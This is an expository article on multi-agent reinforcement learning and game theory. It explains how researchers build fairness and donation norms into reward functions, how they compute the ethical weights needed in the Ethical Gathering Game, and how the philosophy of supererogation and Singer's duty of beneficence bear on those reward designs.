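# Encoding fairness and donation norms as reward terms in multi-agent reinforcement learning

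## Reward, learning and equilibrium among several agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. After each action an agent receives a number, its reward, and over many rounds it shifts towards behaviour that increases its reward. Engineers have applied the method to warehouse robots, board games, driving and automated trading. A smaller group of researchers uses it to study whether agents that pursue their own goals can also learn to follow a moral norm. They usually build the norm into the reward. For example, an agent might lose points for taking charity it does not need and gain points for giving away what it can spare.

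Whether those points change an agent's behavior depends on what it could earn by ignoring them, which depends on what the other agents do. The vocabulary for describing this comes from reinforcement learning and game theory.

### A single agent

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) starts its account with a single agent. The *state* describes the environment at one moment, such as where the agent stands in an orchard and which squares hold apples. In each state the agent picks an *action*, such as a step to the left. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, say 1 for an apple and 0 for an empty square. The agent's *policy* assigns a probability to every action in every state. The model has the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current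 state and action.

A good policy has to look past the next reward, because a step away from one apple may lead to ten. What the agent tries to maximise is therefore its expected *return*, the sum of all its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an apple now counts as 1 and an apple ten steps from now as about 0.35. An agent that picked one apple at every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Albrecht and colleagues give two equivalent interpretations: γ can be the weight the agent gives to later rewards, or 1 − γ can be the chance that the game ends after each step. Under both, they point out, γ is part of the agent's goal rather than a setting to tune until training goes well. Agents with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 are solving different problems and may have different optimal policies.

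The agent normally starts without knowing how the environment works. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, copes with this by keeping a table of estimates Q(s, a), each for the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the agent nudges one estimate towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

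Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes one at random in case the table is wrong.

### Several agents

A *Markov game*, which game theorists call a stochastic game, extends this model to a group. All the agents act at once, the state changes in response to their joint action, and each agent receives its own reward. The model reduces to the single-agent case when there is only one agent, and to a repeatedly played matrix game, defined by a table of payoffs, when there is only one state.

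Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* how other agents change the problem. For any one agent, the probability of reaching a particular next state is an average over everything the others might do, weighted by their policies. When those policies change, the probability can change too, even though the rules of the environment stay the same. A path to the apples that is sensible beside a peaceful neighbour may be foolish beside a violent one. So an agent's best policy generally depends on the others' policies. The policy with the highest expected return against a given set of those policies is called a *best response*.

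A joint policy, meaning one policy for each agent, is a *Nash equilibrium* if every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so that no agent gains by switching alone. A policy is *dominant* if it is a best response to anything the other agents might do. If every agent plays a dominant policy, the result is a dominant equilibrium. Every dominant equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, but many games have Nash equilibria and no dominant policies.

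The Prisoner's Dilemma makes the definitions concrete. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. These are the payoffs that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, print, with the row player's number first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
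| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p. Defecting earns exactly 1 more whatever p is, so it is dominant, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect and earn 1 each. Both would earn 3 if both cooperated. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, but every agent may still be worse off than under another outcome.

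With slightly different payoffs, defection is no longer dominant. In the Stag Hunt, which Leibo and colleagues also present, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. When the other player cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p for cooperating and 1 + 2p for defecting, so cooperation is better only if p is greater than one half. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what each comes to expect of the other.

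When a game has several equilibria, agents may settle on a worse one. This is the equilibrium selection problem, and it persists even when agents have long memories. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) gives the standard example, an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents that always defect are in equilibrium, but so are two that play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move, and the second pair earns more. Making good behaviour an equilibrium is therefore not enough to ensure that agents adopt it. Making it a dominant strategy is far safer, because an agent then has no reason to abandon it when others behave badly.

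### Learning while others learn

The simplest way to train a group of agents is *independent learning*. Each agent runs a single-agent algorithm, such as Q-learning, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Leibo and colleagues trained their agents this way and describe it as a kind of bounded rationality, because no agent reasons about how the others are learning.

Learning is difficult because these surroundings keep changing. Each agent's experience reflects how the others behaved earlier, and they have since changed, partly in response to the agent itself. Murphy shows that this leaves few guarantees, even when two players, each with two actions, adjust their action probabilities in tiny steps, always in the direction that raises their own expected reward. Their strategies may converge or cycle forever, but if they converge, they reach a Nash equilibrium. Larger games are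 harder still. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) notes that even computing a Nash equilibrium is believed to be intractable in general, and that existing convergence results cover games with special structure, such as two-player zero-sum games. When there are too many states for a table of estimates, a neural network has to approximate it, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, notes that global convergence guarantees are missing outside the tabular setting.

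Much of this trouble disappears when an agent has a dominant policy, because the agent does not need to predict what the others will do. Independent learning is then a reasonable way for it to find that policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a learner that keeps sampling both actions will find that defection earns 1 more than cooperation on average at every stage of the other player's training. In the Stag Hunt, the better action changes whenever the other player's rate of cooperation crosses one half, and a learner can end up repeatedly switching actions to follow it.

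### More than one kind of reward

An agent that should gather apples and also keep a norm has two objectives, which one can record separately. The reward at each step is then a vector with one number per objective, and so is the value of a policy, meaning its expected return on each objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that vectors, unlike single numbers, often cannot be ranked from worst to best. If one policy gathers more apples and another keeps the norm better, somebody has to supply a rule for deciding which is preferable.

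*Linear scalarisation* multiplies each objective by a weight and adds up the results. This gives the agent a single reward, which any ordinary learning algorithm can use. *Lexicographic priority* ranks the objectives instead. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines it as maximising the top-ranked reward and then, among the policies that achieve that maximum, maximising the next. The paper's example is Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, in which no amount of obedience makes up for harm to a human. It also gives algorithms that learn such policies, with proofs that they converge for a single agent under certain conditions.

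The two rules can disagree about the same pair of policies. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, illustrate lexicographic order with the value vectors (3, 4, 5) and (3, 5, 3). The leading entries tie and can be dropped. Suppose, as a gloss on their example, that the middle entry measures norm-keeping and the last one apples:

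| | Norm-keeping | Apples | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| **Policy B** | 5 | 3 | 8 |

With equal weights, A scores 9 and B scores 8, so A ranks higher. With lexicographic priority for the norm, B ranks higher because it scores 5 on the norm and A scores 4, so apples are not compared. The weighted sum also ranks B higher once norm-keeping has more than twice the weight of apples. At a weight of 3, for example, A scores 17 and B scores 18. A large enough weight therefore ranks these two policies in the same order as strict priority, but a weighted sum cannot represent every preference a designer might have.

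Designers have often chosen their weights by trial and error. Hayes and colleagues describe the routine for a reservoir that has to generate power, supply irrigation and avoid floods. An engineer assigns a large penalty to a flood and smaller numbers to the rest, trains the agent, and changes the numbers if the result is unsatisfactory. Hayes and colleagues object that this is a "semi-blind manual process", since the engineer sees only the policies that the chosen numbers produce. Doubling the weight on power output also doesn't reliably double the output. Their other objection, which is more relevant to ethics, is that the routine leaves engineers to decide how much flooding an extra unit of power is worth, when that decision belongs to the people who live with the result.

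### Gathering, and the designer's two tasks

Most of the experiments on donation norms derive from Gathering, a game that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017. Two players move about a grid and earn 1 for each apple they collect, and apples grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Firing the beam earns nothing, so the only reason to use it is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of independent learning, agents had become highly aggressive where apples were scarce and much less so where they were plentiful. Agents with a higher discount factor attacked more readily, and the researchers suggest this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version with about 120 apple sites. The Ethical Gathering Game, a variant made for studying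 norms, has agents of unequal ability and a donation box where they can give or take apples.

To write a norm into such a game, a designer must first decide what to reward. This looks easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is an explicit action, but Gathering has no action labelled "defect". Leibo and colleagues had to count how often each agent fired its beam while both players were active, and treat policies trained to high rates as defecting and those trained to low rates as cooperative. A designer must likewise translate a moral norm into events that a program can detect, and the agents will respond to those events rather than to the norm itself.

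The designer must also decide how much the norm counts against self-interest. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues write the combined reward as R₀ + w·Rₑ, where R₀ is the individual reward, Rₑ the ethical reward and w the ethical weight. A small change in w can change the outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table from Leibo and colleagues, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Suppose Rₑ is −1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating (a calculation they do not make). With w = 0.9, defection is still dominant by 0.1, so two agents that learn their best policies both defect and incur the penalty. With w = 1.1, cooperation is dominant and each agent earns 3.

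## Penalties for wrongdoing and bonuses for giving

In the combined reward R₀ + w·Rₑ, an agent can learn about a moral norm only through the ethical reward Rₑ. Researchers who want a learning agent to behave ethically usually work on this term. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), lists 22 papers that change the reward function and only eight that change the policy. It also found that research groups rarely use the same test problems. The only family of problems in common use was the fair sharing of resources among several agents.

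The Ethical Gathering Game belongs to that family. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, build its ethical reward from two functions of the state s and the agent's action a:

Rₑ(s, a) = penalty(s, a) + bonus(s, a)

The normative penalty is zero or negative and applies when an agent violates a moral requirement, for example by taking donations when it is already wealthy. The evaluative bonus is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy acts. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) restates the same definition.

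The penalties and bonuses must satisfy two conditions. *Equal treatment* means that every agent receives the same penalties and bonuses for the same actions. A slow gatherer who gives an apple away gets the same bonus as a fast one, even though it worked harder to get the apple. *No contradiction* means that one action in one state cannot earn both a penalty and a bonus, so the product of the two is always zero. This condition covers only single actions, so an agent that steals an apple and then gives it away receives a penalty for the theft and a bonus for the gift.

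Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep penalties and bonuses as separate parts of the reward so that an agent does not learn to ignore requirements while doing good deeds. They define a policy as *ethical* only if, given what the other agents do, no other policy has a smaller expected total of penalties and no other policy has a larger expected total of bonuses. An agent that takes what it does not need fails this test, even if it earns large bonuses for giving.

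The reward the agent receives is less strict, because it adds the two parts together under one weight. With the game's values, a penalty of 1 and a bonus of 0.7, two gifts outweigh one forbidden taking. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a single agent, the sum is safe if some policy achieves both the best possible penalty total and the best possible bonus total. The highest possible sum is then those two totals added together, and an agent can reach it only by achieving both. The proof does not apply if keeping the norms conflicts with doing the most good.

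### Duty and what goes beyond it

The split comes from moral philosophy. Older theories sorted acts into the obligatory, the forbidden and the merely permitted. In 1958 the philosopher J. O. Urmson pointed to acts that fit none of these headings, such as throwing oneself on a grenade to save others. The act is admirable, but nobody could blame a person for not doing it. Philosophers call such acts *supererogatory*, meaning beyond the call of duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) dates the modern debate from Urmson's article and sets out a scheme that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Chisholm asked of each act both whether it is good or bad to do and whether it is good or bad not to do. The 2023 paper cites Chisholm for its two dimensions, and the 2022 paper gives the rules that lead from each kind of act to a reward:

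| Kind of act | Doing it | Not doing it | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obligatory** | good | bad | penalty for omitting it |
| **Forbidden** | bad | good | penalty for doing it |
| **Indifferent** | neither | neither | 0 |
| **Supererogatory** | good | not bad | bonus for doing it |
| **Offence** | bad | not good | 0 |

Chisholm used "offence" to mean an act that is bad but not forbidden, such as lingering at a restaurant table while others wait for it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give offences a reward of zero to avoid further restricting the agent's choices. The reward therefore does not distinguish an offence from an indifferent act. In the gathering game, keeping surplus apples earns an ethical reward of zero, and would do so whether the designer considered hoarding bad or harmless.

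The encoding also loses the freedom not to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes duties as a fixed minimum that everyone can be expected to meet, and ideals as open-ended and recommended rather than required. It attributes part of the value of a supererogatory act to the person's freedom not to do it. An ethical policy in the sense above has no such freedom, because it must collect the largest possible total of bonuses. An agent that broke no norm but never gave anything away would not count as ethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede in a footnote that their definition seems too restrictive, but defend it as a requirement for proving guarantees, much as game theorists assume that a rational player always maximises its utility. That is a fair reason in mathematical work, but under this definition supererogatory acts differ from duties only in the sign of the reward,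 and the agent must act as if giving were compulsory.

The gathering game is meant to promote the moral value of *beneficence*, acting for the good of others. Philosophers disagree about how much of it is obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, which the 2023 paper refers readers to, describes a continuum from small obligations, like helping a stranger through a heavy door, through rescuing someone in danger at little risk to oneself, to heroic sacrifices that nobody is obliged to make. Bernard Gert held that, outside special roles such as a doctor's, people have no duty of beneficence at all, only a duty not to cause harm. A designer who codes giving as a bonus treats donating as optional, as Gert did, perhaps without intending to.

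### From a written norm to a number

Norms are usually stated in sentences, and someone has to translate them into rewards. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) represents each norm with three parts: a condition under which it applies, an operator that forbids, permits or obliges an action, and the size of the punishment for non-compliance. It also defines an evaluation function that scores how praiseworthy or blameworthy each action is.

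The 2022 paper simplifies this for a single agent. A moral value becomes a pair, a finite set of norms and an evaluation E that scores actions from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly for it). The two must be consistent, so a forbidden action needs a negative score and an obligatory one a score of at least zero. The conversion then takes three steps:

1. For each norm, the agent receives −1 if it performs a forbidden action, or if it does anything else when an obligatory action is available. Otherwise it receives 0.
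2. The normative penalty is the sum of these amounts over all the norms.
3. The evaluative bonus is max(0, E), so positive scores pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero.

The paper's example is an agent that finds garbage in its way as it walks to work. It can carry the garbage to a bin or throw it aside, where it may hit another agent. The designer writes one norm, which forbids hitting the other agent, and scores hitting at −1 and using the bin at 1. The rules turn these scores into a penalty of 1 and a bonus of 1. Throwing the garbage where nobody stands brings neither. The individual reward is 20 at the destination and −1 everywhere else, so a detour to the bin lowers the agent's total individual reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compared the best policies under different weights. A policy that only respected the norm had no expected penalties but half the expected bonus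 of the ethical policy, 0.12 against 0.24. With a penalty alone, a designer would have had no reason to prefer either policy.

Obligations are much more demanding than prohibitions under these rules. In a game with seven actions, prohibiting an action penalizes only that action, while requiring it penalizes the other six.

*Ethics shaping*, an earlier method, uses records of what people do instead of written norms. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) argue that nobody could list every ethically relevant situation and assign each a sensible number, and that the right judgement may change with circumstances. Their method assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time. It estimates how likely a person would be to take each action in each state and compares this with the agent's own probabilities. The agent receives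 a penalty when it is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take, and a bonus for an action that people nearly always take but that it is neglecting. Both amounts are proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so they shrink towards zero as the agent comes to act like people.

In one test, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk. Sixteen babies are in the way, five of them crying, and the robot's own reward is 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to step over fewer quiet babies and comfort more of the crying ones. It comforted more than the simulated people in the data did. Wu and Lin generated that data from random walks that followed two hand-written rules, avoid quiet babies and comfort adjacent crying ones, with probability 0.95. The test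 therefore shows that the method can recover a rule from behaviour that follows it, but not whether records of real shoppers or drivers contain such rules.

Supererogatory acts are often rare, and Wu and Lin's formula penalizes an agent for doing more often what people rarely do. If few people in the data gave away their surplus, an agent would lose reward for donating its own. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues similarly object that learning from observation aligns an agent with human habits, which may not be ethical. They want explicit norms for anything that must hold without exception, such as the rule that a robot sent to buy an object must never steal it.

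### The rules of the Ethical Gathering Game

Two agents move on a four-by-three grid in which three cells grow apples. At each step, an empty apple cell with no agent on it has a 5% chance of producing a new apple. Unlike in the original Gathering game, apples keep growing back even after the agents have picked every one, so the problem is inequality rather than depletion. When both agents step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it.

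Each agent needs k apples to survive, with k set to 10 in the experiments. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions, stay still, donate one apple to a shared box, or take one apple from it. It can use the box from anywhere on the grid. The box holds up to c apples, with c set to 1, 5 or 15. If both agents try to take the last apple in the box, one of them gets it at random. Agents have no beam for attacking each other. Both agents and the box start with no apples.

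The rewards are as follows:

| Event | Individual reward | Normative penalty | Evaluative bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step with fewer than k apples | −1 | | |
| Gathering an apple from the ground | +1 | | |
| Donating an apple | −1 | | |
| Trying to take from the box with k apples or more | | −1 | |
| Donating with more than k apples while the box has room | | | +0.7 |

An agent with fewer than k apples loses 1 at every step, whereas the reward for an apple comes once. With the discount factor of 0.8 that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use, an agent that never reached k would incur a total discounted loss of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 from neediness alone. The box is useful to a poor agent because it can help end this loss, even though taking an apple out earns nothing directly in the paper's payoff table. The normative penalty applies even if the box is empty, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues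 regard the attempt itself as blameworthy. An agent with exactly k apples is penalized for taking and receives no praise for giving. If it gave, it would lose 1 for the apple and then another 1 at every step until it replaced the apple.

In the 2022 notation, the ethical columns contain one prohibition, on taking from the box at k or above, and one positive evaluation, 0.7 for donating above k. The game has no obligations. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration, say that choosing a proper ethical reward is difficult, and recommend that an ethics expert oversee any real application. They also prove that the exact size of the bonus does not matter. If a gift earned 2.34 instead of 0.7, their procedure would find a different ethical weight that made the same ethical behaviour worthwhile.

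### If giving is a duty

It is harder to settle whether to reward giving or penalize the failure to give. The 2023 paper introduces praiseworthy acts with the example of rescuing someone who is drowning. This is an odd choice, because the best-known discussion of such a rescue treats it as a duty. In *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, written in 1971, Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning, and argues that not wanting to muddy one's clothes is no excuse for letting the child die. He derives this from the principle that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The same principle covers money for famine relief. On Singer's view, somebody who buys new clothes for show and gives nothing has done wrong, not just passed up a chance to be generous.

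A surplus apple is comparable to the new clothes in Singer's example. It does not help its owner survive, while a neighbour below the threshold loses 1 at every step. Anyone who accepts Singer's principle should therefore treat donation as an obligation in the reward table and penalise the agent for keeping what it could give.

One objection to the principle, which Singer takes from Urmson and Henry Sidgwick, is that a moral code must stay within reach of ordinary people. If it is too demanding, they may ignore all of it, including the ban on murder. Singer replies that what people are able and likely to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. Giving half of one's income sounds absurd where giving 5% counts as very generous, but it might not in a society with other standards. Later critics still found the principle too demanding, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia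 of Philosophy, Singer eventually suggested advocating a public minimum of around 10% of income. A designer could copy that compromise with a penalty for giving less than a quota and a bonus for anything above it.

Singer's duty also depends on need. People who know that others have already given enough have no obligation to add more. A faithful penalty would therefore stop once the neighbour had k apples. But an agent in the game observes both positions, the apples on the ground, the state of the box and its own apples, but not how many apples its neighbour has. The nearest available condition is that the box has room, which the bonus already uses.

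Suppose, then, that a designer replaces the bonus of 0.7 for donating with a penalty of 0.7 for doing anything else while holding more than k apples and facing a box with room. The 2022 rules would set the penalty at 1, but the 2020 version lets the designer choose, and equal sizes make for a cleaner comparison. Let the ethical weight be 2, so that both amounts become 1.4. The figures from here on are calculations from the game's rules and do not appear in the papers. For an agent with one surplus apple, the rewards at a single step are:

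| | With the bonus | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Donate** | −1 + 1.4 = 0.4 | −1 |
| **Keep** | 0 | −1.4 |
| **Advantage of donating** | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If this were the agent's only decision, the designs would be interchangeable. Both make donating better by 0.4.

But the agent also decides whether to have a surplus. Suppose an agent with exactly k apples is standing beside another apple, the discount factor is 0.8, and the box always has room. We count only the rewards from that apple.

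| | No ethical reward | With the bonus | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave the apple** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Pick it and keep it** | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1.4 × 4 = −4.6 |
| **Pick it and donate it at the next step** | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.32 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |

(The factor 4 is the discounted number of later steps, 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + ….) With the bonus, the apple is worth at most 1.32 to the agent, more than the 1 it would be worth to an agent with no ethics. With the penalty, it is worth at most 0.2, and only because the reward for picking it arrives one step before the loss from giving it away. To an agent that already has the extra apple, it is worth 0.4 with the bonus and −1 with the penalty.

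The general relation is simple. In every state where a gift is due, the penalty design pays exactly 1.4 less than the bonus design, whatever the agent does. In all other states they pay the same. For any policy, therefore:

return with penalty = return with bonus − 1.4 × (expected discounted number of steps in states where a gift is due)

If the difference applied in every state, it would lower all policies' returns equally and leave their ranking unchanged. The theorem about the size of the bonus covers such uniform changes and rescaling, but not this swap, because agents can affect how much time they spend with a surplus.

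Agents can affect it by giving promptly, for example. Delaying a gift by one step lowers an agent's return by 0.08 under the bonus, because it receives the same 0.4 later, and by 1.2 under the penalty. A penalty can also work at a much lower weight. An agent that keeps a surplus apple forever loses 0.7w at every step, for a discounted total of 3.5w, so giving the apple away at a loss of 1 is better when w is above about 0.29. With the bonus, w must be above 1.43.

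Agents can also avoid a surplus by gathering only what they need. Under the penalty, an agent that stops at k apples breaks no norm and counts as ethical, although it contributes nothing to the box. Under the bonus, it does not count as ethical, because it has missed bonuses it could have earned. The "optional" version of giving therefore requires an agent to gather apples to give away, while the "compulsory" version only forbids keeping more than it needs. The bonus may well be better for a poor neighbour, since it gives the rich agent a strong reason to keep the box supplied.

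The bonus also lets the rich agent benefit from its neighbour's need. Suppose the box is full, the rich agent has apples to spare, and the poor agent takes one from the box. Under the bonus, the rich agent now has a chance to gain 0.4, whereas under the penalty it faces a loss of 1 and would have done better if the poor agent had left the box alone.

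## How heavily the ethical reward must be weighted

At an ethical weight of 2, an agent in the Ethical Gathering Game gains 0.4 by giving away a surplus apple, but this gain alone doesn't show that the weight is high enough to make the agent follow the norms for a whole game. *Ethical embedding* calculates the weight needed, which is usually found by trial and error.

The reward at each step is

R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

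where R_N and R_E are the penalty and the bonus that make up the ethical reward. Only the ratio between the individual and ethical weights affects which policy is best, so the weight on R₀ can stay at 1. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the same w for every agent, because they think it unfair to pay some agents more than others for behaving ethically.

Their 2023 paper gives the immediate rewards for one state of the game, in which both agents have surplus apples, the box is partly full and no apples are nearby:

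| Action | Immediate reward |
|---|---|
| **Donate** | 0.7w − 1 |
| **Take from the box** | −w |
| **Anything else** | 0 |

In this state an agent's reward does not depend on what the other agent does. Any positive weight makes taking worse than doing nothing. Donating beats doing nothing only if 0.7w is greater than 1, which gives the earlier threshold of about 1.43. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues computed higher weights for the full game, between 1.9 and 2.6, because their method compares the returns of whole policies instead of the rewards for one action.

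### Comparing whole policies

*Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, introduced the method for a single agent. It looks for the ethical policy with the highest individual return, which the later papers call the *best-ethical* policy, and for the smallest weight on the ethical reward that makes this policy better for the agent than every unethical one.

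Suppose a policy has an expected individual return V₀ and an expected ethical return Vₑ. Its weighted return is V₀ + wVₑ. On a graph with w along the bottom, this is a straight line that starts at height V₀ and has slope Vₑ. The best-ethical policy may start low, but no line is steeper, so at some weight it rises above all the unethical policies and stays there. It overtakes its last rival at

w = (individual return given up) / (ethical return gained)

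Their example is an early version of the garbage game described earlier, in which the penalty and the bonus are both 10. Three policies are each optimal for some range of weights:

| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Throw the garbage anywhere** | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| **Only avoid hitting the other agent** | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| **Take the garbage to a bin** | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

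Switching from the second policy to the third lowers the agent's individual return by 0.84 and raises its ethical return by 1.2, so the agent prefers the third only if the ethical weight exceeds 0.84/1.2 = 0.7. With a weight of 0.6, the agent would never hit anybody but would earn only half the available bonus.

The algorithm first computes the *convex hull*, the set of policies that are each optimal for some weight. It then takes the two policies with the highest ethical returns and, for every possible starting state, solves for the weight at which the first overtakes the second. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that the other policies can be ignored because the most ethical policy overtakes them at lower weights. Most of the computing time goes into finding the convex hull.

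A weight is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards it multiplies. If the penalty and bonus in this game were 1 instead of 10, the same behaviour would need a weight of 7.

The 2021 paper also proves that a sufficient weight always exists for a single agent, provided that at least one ethical policy exists. It links this premise to the principle that "ought implies can". A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies (those that never choose at random). Each unethical policy has a lower ethical return than the ethical ones in at least one state. Raising w magnifies that gap until it outweighs any advantage in individual return. Each unethical policy therefore stops being optimal at some weight, and because there are finitely many, one weight is high enough to exclude them all. The remaining policies have equal ethical returns, so the weighted sum ranks them by individual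 return. It then selects the same policies as lexicographic priority for ethics.

### When the other agents matter

With several agents, the reward an agent gives up by behaving ethically can depend on what the others do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want a weight that works whatever the other agents do, so that each agent can learn its policy independently.

Their existence theorem needs a stronger premise than the single-agent one. Every agent must have an *ethically dominant* policy, one that counts as ethical whatever the other agents do. That policy must also earn the agent the highest individual return of any ethical policy, whatever the others do. If every agent has such a policy, some positive weight on the ethical reward makes these policies a dominant equilibrium.

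The proof extends the argument about finitely many policies. If a policy is not ethically dominant, it earns a lower ethical return than the ethical policy against some behaviour of the other agents. A large enough weight makes it the worse choice in that case, so no unethical policy can be dominant at that weight. The other half of the argument is that, with enough weight, the ethical policy is a best response to anything the other agents might do. This appears in an earlier workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*.

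The workshop paper also states that every Nash equilibrium is ethical at any weight slightly above the minimum. The 2023 theorem guarantees only that at least one dominant equilibrium is ethical, so there may be other, unethical equilibria in which agents could settle.

For the gathering game, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue, without formal proof, that the premise holds because an agent's best-ethical policy is the same whatever its neighbour does. With fewer than k apples, the agent gathers from both the ground and the box. Once it has k, it stops taking from the box and donates any surplus while the box has room. When the box is full, it keeps gathering from the ground. It is debatable whether these rules always collect the largest possible bonus.

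The theorem establishes that a weight exists but doesn't give its size. To calculate one, the researchers add an assumption called Condition 1. Under this condition, a weight high enough to make an agent behave ethically when all the others already do is high enough whatever the others do. They have in mind goals that a few agents can achieve for everyone. One rescuer is enough to save the child in Singer's pond, so a passer-by is hardest to motivate when somebody else is already wading in.

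The Stag Hunt, described earlier, shows how the condition can fail. (This calculation does not appear in the papers.) Suppose a designer penalises defection by 1 and multiplies the penalty by w:

| | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other player cooperates** | 4 | 3 − w | any |
| **Other player defects** | 0 | 1 − w | above 1 |

A designer who assumed that the other player cooperates might choose a weight of 0.1, which would leave mutual defection as an equilibrium. Any weight above 1 makes cooperation dominant, so the existence theorem applies here, but a method that relies on Condition 1 could miss such a weight. The Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies Condition 1 because the gain from defecting in that game is always 1.

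In the gathering game, the main support for Condition 1 is the table of immediate rewards for one state. This is weak evidence, because in other states the agents affect each other's rewards. The more efficient agent gets any apple that both step onto, and either agent can fill the last space in the box.

### The exact calculation

The full procedure for several agents has four steps:

1. **Find the reference policy.** Fix the other agents' policies arbitrarily, and find the policy that is best for the remaining agent under lexicographic priority for ethics. Repeat this for each agent and combine the results. In the gathering game, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had the other agent stand still. The choice makes no difference if the premise of the theorem holds, because the same policy is best against any behaviour.
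2. **Fix the other agents at their reference policies.** This leaves an ordinary single-agent problem.
3. **Compute each agent's minimum weight**, as in the garbage example.
4. **Take the largest of these weights** and use it for everyone.

The workshop paper applies the procedure to a garbage game in which both agents learn. The right agent starts one square closer to its destination than the left agent does. Taking the garbage to the bin lowers the right agent's individual return from 2.27 to 0.59 and the left agent's from 0.59 to −0.59, but raises each agent's ethical return by 2.4. The minimum weights are 1.68/2.4 = 0.7 for the right agent and 1.18/2.4 = 0.49 for the left. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take the larger weight and add 0.01 so that the right agent prefers the ethical policy instead of being indifferent between the two.

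The published explanation is that the left agent has a longer trip and a smaller individual return, so a smaller reward is enough to change its behaviour. Discounting accounts for the exact figures. With the single-agent version's discount factor of 0.7, the published returns match a one-step detour for each agent, from five steps to six on the right and from six to seven on the left. The same delay reduces the right agent's return more because its reward of 20 was due sooner.

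In the gathering game with a five-apple box, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found that the less efficient agent needed an ethical weight of 2.6 and the more efficient one needed 1.6, so they used 2.6 for both. A weight of 2 would have been enough only for the more efficient agent, even though it gives either agent a net gain in reward from a single gift.

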